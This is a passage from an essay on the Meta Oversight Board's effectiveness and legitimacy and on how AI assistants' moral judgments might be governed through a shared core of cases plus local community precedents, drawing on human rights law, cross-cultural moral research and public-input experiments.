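### How many recommendations has Meta adopted?

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021. For 74% of them, Meta had implemented the recommendation, was working on it, or said it was already doing what the Board recommended. The Board's five-year report, from December 2025, says Meta had "implemented" 75% of more than 300. This figure may use the same broad definition, since the two percentages are so close. If so, the share Meta has fully carried out is lower.

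*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives the newest total. Meta says it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal. The report's appendix lists 89 recommendations by their status in the second half of the year. Meta classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and planned no further updates on the other two.

Meta may mark a recommendation "complete" without having fully carried it out. In the Kenyan case, the Board asked Meta to give users a chance to correct a possible violation themselves, as an earlier feature had done by warning people when they posted. The Board also wanted data showing that such features worked. Meta answered that it already had comparable tools, gave figures for a short course that lets users erase a first strike, and declared the recommendation fully implemented. The course may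 well help, but users take it after Meta has removed their post.

The Board has measured the effects of some rulings. In a case about Iran's 2022 protests, it ruled that a slogan often translated as "death to Khamenei" meant "down with Khamenei" in that context. After Meta changed its approach, Instagram posts with the slogan rose by 29% across the accounts the Board tracked. Such figures show that Meta allowed more speech, but not whether it judged each post correctly.

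### Is the Board legitimate?

Critics point out that the Board can review only a small fraction of appeals. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. The Board can take up to 90 days to select a standard case and aims to decide it within another 90. It can affect most users only when its decisions are applied to copies of the same post, or through its precedents and recommendations. Meta carries out most of that work.

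The Board also depends on Meta for money and information. Meta funds it through a trust and appoints the trustees. Meta can't withdraw money it has already given, but that funding lasts only until 2027. It can withhold information for reasons such as privacy and technical difficulty. The Board admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025) quotes Ben Wyskida of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, an independent group of critics, who thinks the members should resign together because Meta has sidelined them.

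Others defend the Board by comparing it to an international court. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* treats it as a human rights tribunal in practice, and argues that the features its critics dislike are strengths that help the Board gain authority and develop norms. An article in Just Security describes the Board as a meaningful check on Meta's power and cites its Community Notes advice as an example.

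The comparison with human rights courts answers some of the criticism of the Board. These courts also hear a small share of possible complaints, and they depend on the governments they judge to fund them and comply with their rulings. But many governments jointly fund such a court, so no single one controls its budget, whereas Meta is the Board's only defendant and its main source of money.

Another objection is that human rights law isn't a neutral standard for a global company, because countries don't all accept it on the same terms. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a reservation about its article on hate speech, and Saudi Arabia has never joined. Even people who accept the treaty can disagree about what it requires. In the Zwarte Piet case, board members applied the same conditions to the same video and disagreed about whether removing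 it was necessary. International courts can leave some such questions to each state, under a doctrine called the margin of appreciation, but a company with users everywhere has to decide who would take the state's role.

Human rights law is still useful as a shared standard because it requires the Board to explain why a restriction is needed and whether a milder one would work, which a simple vote would not require. People in the Netherlands or Kenya can also challenge the specific reasons the Board publishes.

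### From public posts to private conversations

In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Board member Nossel argues that AI companies need some of the same safeguards. Nossel objects that Anthropic trains Claude to weigh competing values behind the scenes, without giving users a right to an explanation or an appeal. An article excerpted by The Living Library argues instead that an internal court at each AI company would work far better than the Board's model. Either an internal court or a body like the Board would face problems that the Board largely avoids because it reviews public posts.

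The first problem is that a case base built from users' appeals would contain many complaints about refusals and very few about harmful help. The Board hears appeals from people who want their own posts restored and from people who want posts they reported removed. In a private conversation with an assistant, usually only the user knows what it said. The daughter in B could appeal if the assistant refused to write the false letter, but her father wouldn't know to appeal if it agreed. The company could correct the imbalance by reviewing a random sample of conversations, though users would lose some privacy. The Board has no experience reviewing private conversations, since its bylaws exclude messages on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

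A private case also provides less evidence. In the Myanmar case, the Board could consider that nobody had reported the post in half a million views, and members of the public could comment on what it meant. A panel couldn't publish the daughter's conversation without exposing her family. It could invent a similar case for discussion, but the changes might remove a fact that matters, such as whether the hospital addressed its letter to the father.

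The rule about identical content would also be of little use to an assistant, because two people rarely describe a family problem in the same words. The remedy would be weaker too, because a ruling made after the father has read the letter can help only other families.

Finally, some reasons for restricting public posts don't apply to private conversations with an assistant. The Zwarte Piet majority was mainly concerned about degrading images accumulating where Black users would see them. If a Dutch parent asked an assistant to help plan the same costumes for a party at home, no public audience would see the answer. An assistant could still spread the custom by helping in thousands of homes, but that is a different kind of harm, and the Board's decision provides no evidence about it.

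## A shared core with local cases

The Oversight Board starts from one set of rules and lets local facts affect how they apply. A mixed design leaves much more to the communities. Each community keeps its own binding cases, and only a small shared core of cases or limits binds everyone. A community can consider cases from elsewhere but doesn't have to follow them.

Many people on both sides could accept the outline of a shared core with local cases, partly because each can imagine the core they would like. The proposal is harder to assess until someone specifies what the assistant does and what the core contains.

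### A procedure in four steps

1. The assistant checks whether the request matches a case or limit in the core. If it does, that verdict is binding.
2. Otherwise, it retrieves the closest cases from the local base of the person the decision mainly affects, and sets aside any that differ in some critical respect. If any remain, their majority verdict is binding.
3. If none remain, it consults other communities' cases, each labeled with its provenance. It weighs their verdicts and reasons but can depart from them.
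4. It records disagreement, such as a split among the local precedents, a foreign verdict that contradicts the local one, or a core limit that overrides local judges. The local judges see the record and can judge the case themselves.

The last step requires a search of the other bases even when local cases have already decided the matter, but only for the record.

Caputo distinguishes vertical precedent, by which higher courts bind lower ones, from horizontal precedent, by which a court follows its own past decisions. The shared core works like vertical precedent, and a local base works like horizontal precedent. Neither applies at the third step, and Caputo notes that a judge's values matter more when a new case differs from past ones. A language model's own leanings would therefore have the most influence on questions a community hasn't judged, which are most numerous in small communities.

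### A father who has said what he wants

Suppose the core contains two limits on deceiving relatives. The assistant must not help anyone deceive a relative to get the relative's property. It also must not help anyone deceive a competent adult about their own health if that person has asked for the truth.

The daughter again wants a letter saying that her father has an infection. In one version, he is of sound mind and has told her and his doctor that he wants to hear everything. The second limit applies, so the assistant declines to write the letter in both A and B and offers to help her talk to her father.

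Removing that limit from the core might not change the answer. A's stored cases concern fathers who had said nothing. Applied properly, the selection step would exclude them, because this father's request is a critical difference. The assistant would then consult B's cases, which favor declining. The limit matters mainly if A's judges have considered a case where the father asked for the truth and they still answered "help". It would then protect the father by overriding their decision.

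In the other version, the father has said he doesn't want to hear bad news. Neither limit applies here, and A's cases support helping even more clearly than before. B's judges declined to deceive fathers who had said nothing because they thought a man's illness was his own business. Here, that reason favors respecting his wish not to know, so their earlier verdicts don't fit. The assistant could treat A's cases as persuasive precedents and help a daughter in B write a letter that omits the diagnosis but keeps the instructions about medicines. The letter should probably not mention an infection, since the father hasn't agreed to be told anything false.

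| What the father has said | Does a core limit apply? | Answer in A | Answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to be told | Yes | Decline | Decline |
| He doesn't want to be told | No | Help | Help with a letter that omits the diagnosis |
| Nothing | No | Help | Decline |

The two communities disagree about the whole request only when the father has said nothing. The other two rows correspond to provisions in the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which entitles people to know about their own health and also protects their wish not to know. Some member states have never joined the convention.

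This result depends on the judges having recorded their reasons. It also depends on the daughter's honesty, because she may be the assistant's only source for what her father said. If she knows the assistant will decline when he has asked for the truth, she has a motive to say he hasn't.

### Two proposals for a universal layer

Nobody has built this exact procedure, but *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) describes a similar division for a system based on language models. A universal layer defines a moral threshold, and a local layer adapts the system to a community within that threshold.

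Yaacov's threshold limits which arguments the system may consider, instead of listing forbidden acts. It rules out arbitrary criteria, clearly indefensible outcomes, and norms whose only justification is that some group holds them. Developers would first train the system on philosophical ethics, leaving out relativism. They would then train it on cases where a respectable principle leads to a terrible conclusion, such as a utilitarian argument for killing one person to give their organs to five others.

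A community can then add values from its traditions, religious texts or professional codes, and the system learns from people's choices how much weight to give each value. One country might put merit above equality, and people in a high-crime society might accept less privacy in exchange for more safety. But no community may discriminate against a religious minority or deny basic rights to undocumented immigrants.

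A filter on arguments could handle situations that no list anticipates, but it would be harder to check. Anyone can read a core made of cases and object to one of them, while a trained sense of which arguments are admissible is spread through a model's weights. Yaacov wants the system to reason in ordinary language that people can inspect. That would help, but the paper is a conceptual sketch with no experiment showing that the stated reasoning controls what the system does.

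In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) suggest that organizations could anchor AI to values that recur across many cultures. Their examples are bodily and psychological safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life, and taking part in a moral community.

Laukkonen and colleagues concede that not everyone accepts these values and that people interpret them differently. Some political and cultural traditions rank them below collective stability or the authority of institutions. Laukkonen and colleagues would therefore also choose values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, and they call the design of AI "an inescapable exercise in normative choice" when values are fundamentally opposed. This changes their argument, because if they would keep pluralism in the core over the objections of people who reject it, a value's popularity no longer justifies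 its place there.

### What sixty societies have in common

The best-known evidence for shared values comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019). They theorize that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and so predict that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of cooperative behavior as good.

To test this, they searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about morality in 60 societies from six regions. They read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded each time a passage presented one of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. The behavior was presented as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open stealing because it showed dominance. Seven other passages about the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

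| Behavior | Societies with evidence that people consider it good |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favors and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

Curry and colleagues found no society that considered any of the seven values bad, so the low figure for dividing resources doesn't mean that 51 societies reject it. They also recorded more of the values in societies that ethnographers had written more about. But the test was lenient, because a passing mention of "property rights" counted as evidence that people thought respecting property was good.

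These findings are strong evidence against the claim that societies share no moral values, but they are much less useful for deciding what to put in a shared core. In the diagnosis example, a daughter in A could say that she is helping her family by sparing her father the news, while a daughter in B could say that she is showing her father respect by telling him. People in both communities may hold both values and rank them differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first, but their sources didn't let them measure how people resolve such conflicts. They did find 18 further passages in which two of the seven values clashed, and in half of them family conflicted with group.

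The list omits truth-telling, the value most relevant to the false letter. Curry and colleagues name it among the moral matters their theory has yet to explain. In a comment published with their paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom notes that walking up to a stranger and hitting them is probably wrong everywhere, yet the seven behaviors don't include refraining from it. A limit on unprovoked violence seems a better candidate for a shared core than a duty to be brave.

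Some of the shared values would make a bad core even if everyone held them. Returning injuries includes revenge, and helping one's group includes favoring its members over outsiders. Deferring to superiors could require the woman in B to give up her job if her husband told her to. Societies that agreed on property still differed widely on who could own what, and in some of them people could own one another. A core drawn from what most societies praise would do little to protect people from their own society.

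A developer could look for agreement on cases instead of values. If the judges in every community independently refused to help the daughter who wants her father's house, that verdict could enter the core even if they gave different reasons. This would be what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. It would commit the communities to much less than a general ban on deceiving relatives, which A doesn't accept. The core would be small and grow slowly, and it would exclude any limit that even one community rejects.

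### How a human rights court leaves room for local morals

The closest legal model for the mixed design is the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member of the Council of Europe, but national authorities apply it first, and the court reviews what they did. On some questions it allows them some discretion, known as the margin of appreciation.

The leading case on morals is *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside, a London publisher, brought out an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. In 1971 the police seized the stock, and the English courts convicted Handyside under the obscenity laws and ordered the books destroyed. Translations circulated freely in most member states, and nobody was convicted over the book in Scotland. Handyside argued that the ban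 therefore couldn't have been "necessary in a democratic society", which the convention requires restrictions on speech to be.

He lost by thirteen votes to one. *Freedom of Expression is Fundamental to Society*, a summary of the case, quotes the court's finding that Europe had no "uniform European conception of morals". The court thought national authorities were better placed than an international judge to say what morals required in their own countries. Most other states allowed the book, but this did not make the English decision a breach. B's verdict likewise stands in the mixed design, even if most other communities have decided differently.

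But the court also asked whether the English authorities had given relevant and sufficient reasons, and it looked at the evidence for them. The book was meant for readers aged twelve to eighteen, cost only thirty pence, and contained passages that the English judges thought could encourage children to do harmful or even criminal things. The court also noted that the authorities had taken no action against a revised edition, which suggested they had restricted no more than they thought necessary. Anyone reviewing local cases would also need a record of the reasons behind each decision.

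The judges also tied their approval to the time of the English decision. As EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook* points out, moral values can change, and a British publisher released the uncensored text in 2014. This is another reason to review local cases regularly, as Meta does with its slur lists.

### When other countries agree

The margin is wider on some questions than on others. The court often looks for a European consensus, which Branda describes in *Minority Rights between the European Consensus* as how uniform the member states' laws on a topic are. The more the states agree, the less room the court tends to leave a state that differs. In *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), the court ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men, partly because most member states no longer criminalized it.

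The European Court of Human Rights doesn't always follow the consensus among member states. In *A, B and C v Ireland* (2010), it accepted that most of them allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did. It still upheld the Irish restrictions for two of the three women who had complained, giving weight to the moral views of the Irish people.

An assistant could treat consensus in a similar way. If nine of ten communities had declined a request and the tenth had approved it, the procedure could include asking the tenth community's judges to review their decision and give reasons. It would have to count communities instead of cases, because A might have more cases than all the others together. It also could not let the nine communities overrule the tenth, because foreign cases would then be binding instead of persuasive.

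The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, in *Margin of appreciation, consensus, and universal standards* (1999), objects that international courts fail minorities when they defer to states. He accepts more deference on policies that affect everyone in a society alike, since people who dislike them can try to change them through politics. A minority that keeps losing the vote can't rely on politics and may have only an international court to turn to. Looking for consensus among states doesn't solve the problem, because national laws mostly reflect what majorities want, and if most states neglect the same minority, their consensus supports that neglect.

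In *Dudgeon*, consensus helped a minority, but only after most other countries had changed their laws. Benvenisti's objection therefore holds for any group that has not yet won such changes elsewhere. This suggests that, in the mixed design, how much the core leaves to each community should vary with who bears the burden of a verdict. A community could have wide discretion over funeral customs that its members share, and much less over verdicts that fall on people with little say among its judges, including its internal minorities.

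McGoldrick argues in *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation* that the reasons for the margin apply equally to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty on which the Oversight Board mainly relies, and that the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, should adopt the doctrine. The committee has refused to use it for freedom of expression. An AI company would be in a weaker position than a treaty body to grant or withhold discretion, because states agreed to the treaties and to the bodies that interpret them, while no community has agreed to the company's core.

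### Who writes the core and who applies it

The most serious objection to the mixed design is that a company could give fifty communities their own case bases and still keep most of the power, if its staff wrote the shared core and decided which requests fell under it.

Even a core meant to exclude only unreasonable views can settle disputed questions. Yaacov's threshold excludes a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million others. Many readers will agree, but some religious believers and followers of Kant hold that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the numbers. The universal layer would exclude their view before local adaptation began. A core needn't be liberal, either. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values, which the Communist Party defines.

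The power to classify cases is harder to see. Suppose the core forbids helping to deceive patients who have asked for the truth. Someone has to decide whether a letter that omits the diagnosis deceives, whether "don't worry me with details" is a request not to know, and whether a frightened man on strong painkillers is competent. A reviewer who reads "deceive" broadly and "asked" loosely could bring nearly all of A's cases under the core without changing its wording.

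Ordinary errors have a similar effect. Suppose 2% of requests really fall under the core, and the software catches all of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would then apply the core to 6.9% of all requests, and the local base should have decided 71% of those. Because core cases are rare, even a fairly accurate check would override communities by mistake more often than it would correctly apply the core.

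A company could reduce both problems by sending doubtful requests to the local base, publishing its reasons for each kind of override, and letting local judges appeal to a panel the company doesn't appoint. The record of disagreement would also help, because if the core overrode B's judges ten times as often as A's, people in B could see that and ask why.

Sending doubtful requests to the local base protects B from the company, but it leaves a dissenter in B with less protection from B. Benvenisti's concern would instead support reading the core more broadly whenever the affected person has no voice among the local judges. No single rule for doubtful cases can minimize both dangers, so how broadly to read the core depends on whether a particular group has more to fear from a distant company or from its own majority.

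Communities could also write the core together. If every community had to approve each limit, no company or large community could impose its own. But unanimity would be hard to reach. If each community had an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposed limit, the chance that all would accept it would be 35% with ten communities and 0.5% with fifty. Real communities would agree more often about grave wrongs, but a unanimity rule would still let one community's leaders block a limit that protects the people they mistreat.

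### What happened when communities wrote the guidance

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, has tried several ways of involving the public in writing such rules. It worked with Anthropic to ask about a thousand Americans, chosen to represent the public, to propose and vote on principles for a model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a model trained on the result showed less bias on several social measures and did equally well on standard tests. This is encouraging evidence that public input needn't make a model worse. But if Americans wrote the core, everyone else would have to follow judgments they had no part in making.

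OpenAI later surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where their views differed from its own. It rejected some of the public's proposals as too risky, including ones to allow erotica and customized political content. Those may have been good decisions, but they show that the company still decided which changes to adopt.

CIP's *Community Models* describes a project that let individual communities write a constitution for a model. Members proposed principles and voted on them. The software grouped voters with similar opinions and, much like Community Notes, kept only principles with high support in every group. When someone asked the model a question, it compared the question with the constitution, drafted an answer, checked the draft against the principles and revised it.

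The same voting method could help fill a shared core, and it is less strict than requiring unanimity. But it protects people only if there are enough of them, and they vote alike often enough, for the software to identify them as a group. It also can't produce a protection that even one large group opposes.

CIP gives three examples of communities that finished the process: journalists in Sri Lanka, digital influencers in Nigeria, and the Second Life Project, a group of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Members of the last group wanted a model that would send them to a lawyer before a parole officer. They knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients say, so standard advice could put them at risk. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this, which makes it a good example of what a local base could add.

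Many participants then hardly used the models they had shaped. CIP thinks this is because people mostly use chatbots alone and can get what they want by changing their prompts. It also found that members agreed easily on ideas such as "be fair" but had much more trouble saying what these should mean for a model's behavior. CIP now suggests starting from specific situations that existing models handle badly, which would bring the method close to collecting cases. The project shows that groups can write such guidance, but it reports no measurements of how well the models' answers matched the communities' judgments.

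CIP concluded that community guidance is more useful where an institution runs the system and individuals can't prompt around its rules, as in a school district, a court or a hospital. An assistant that explains a hospital's letters would be one such system. If the hospital asked patients on admission how much they want to know, in line with Blackhall and colleagues' advice to doctors, the assistant would have the father's own answer before his daughter asked for anything.
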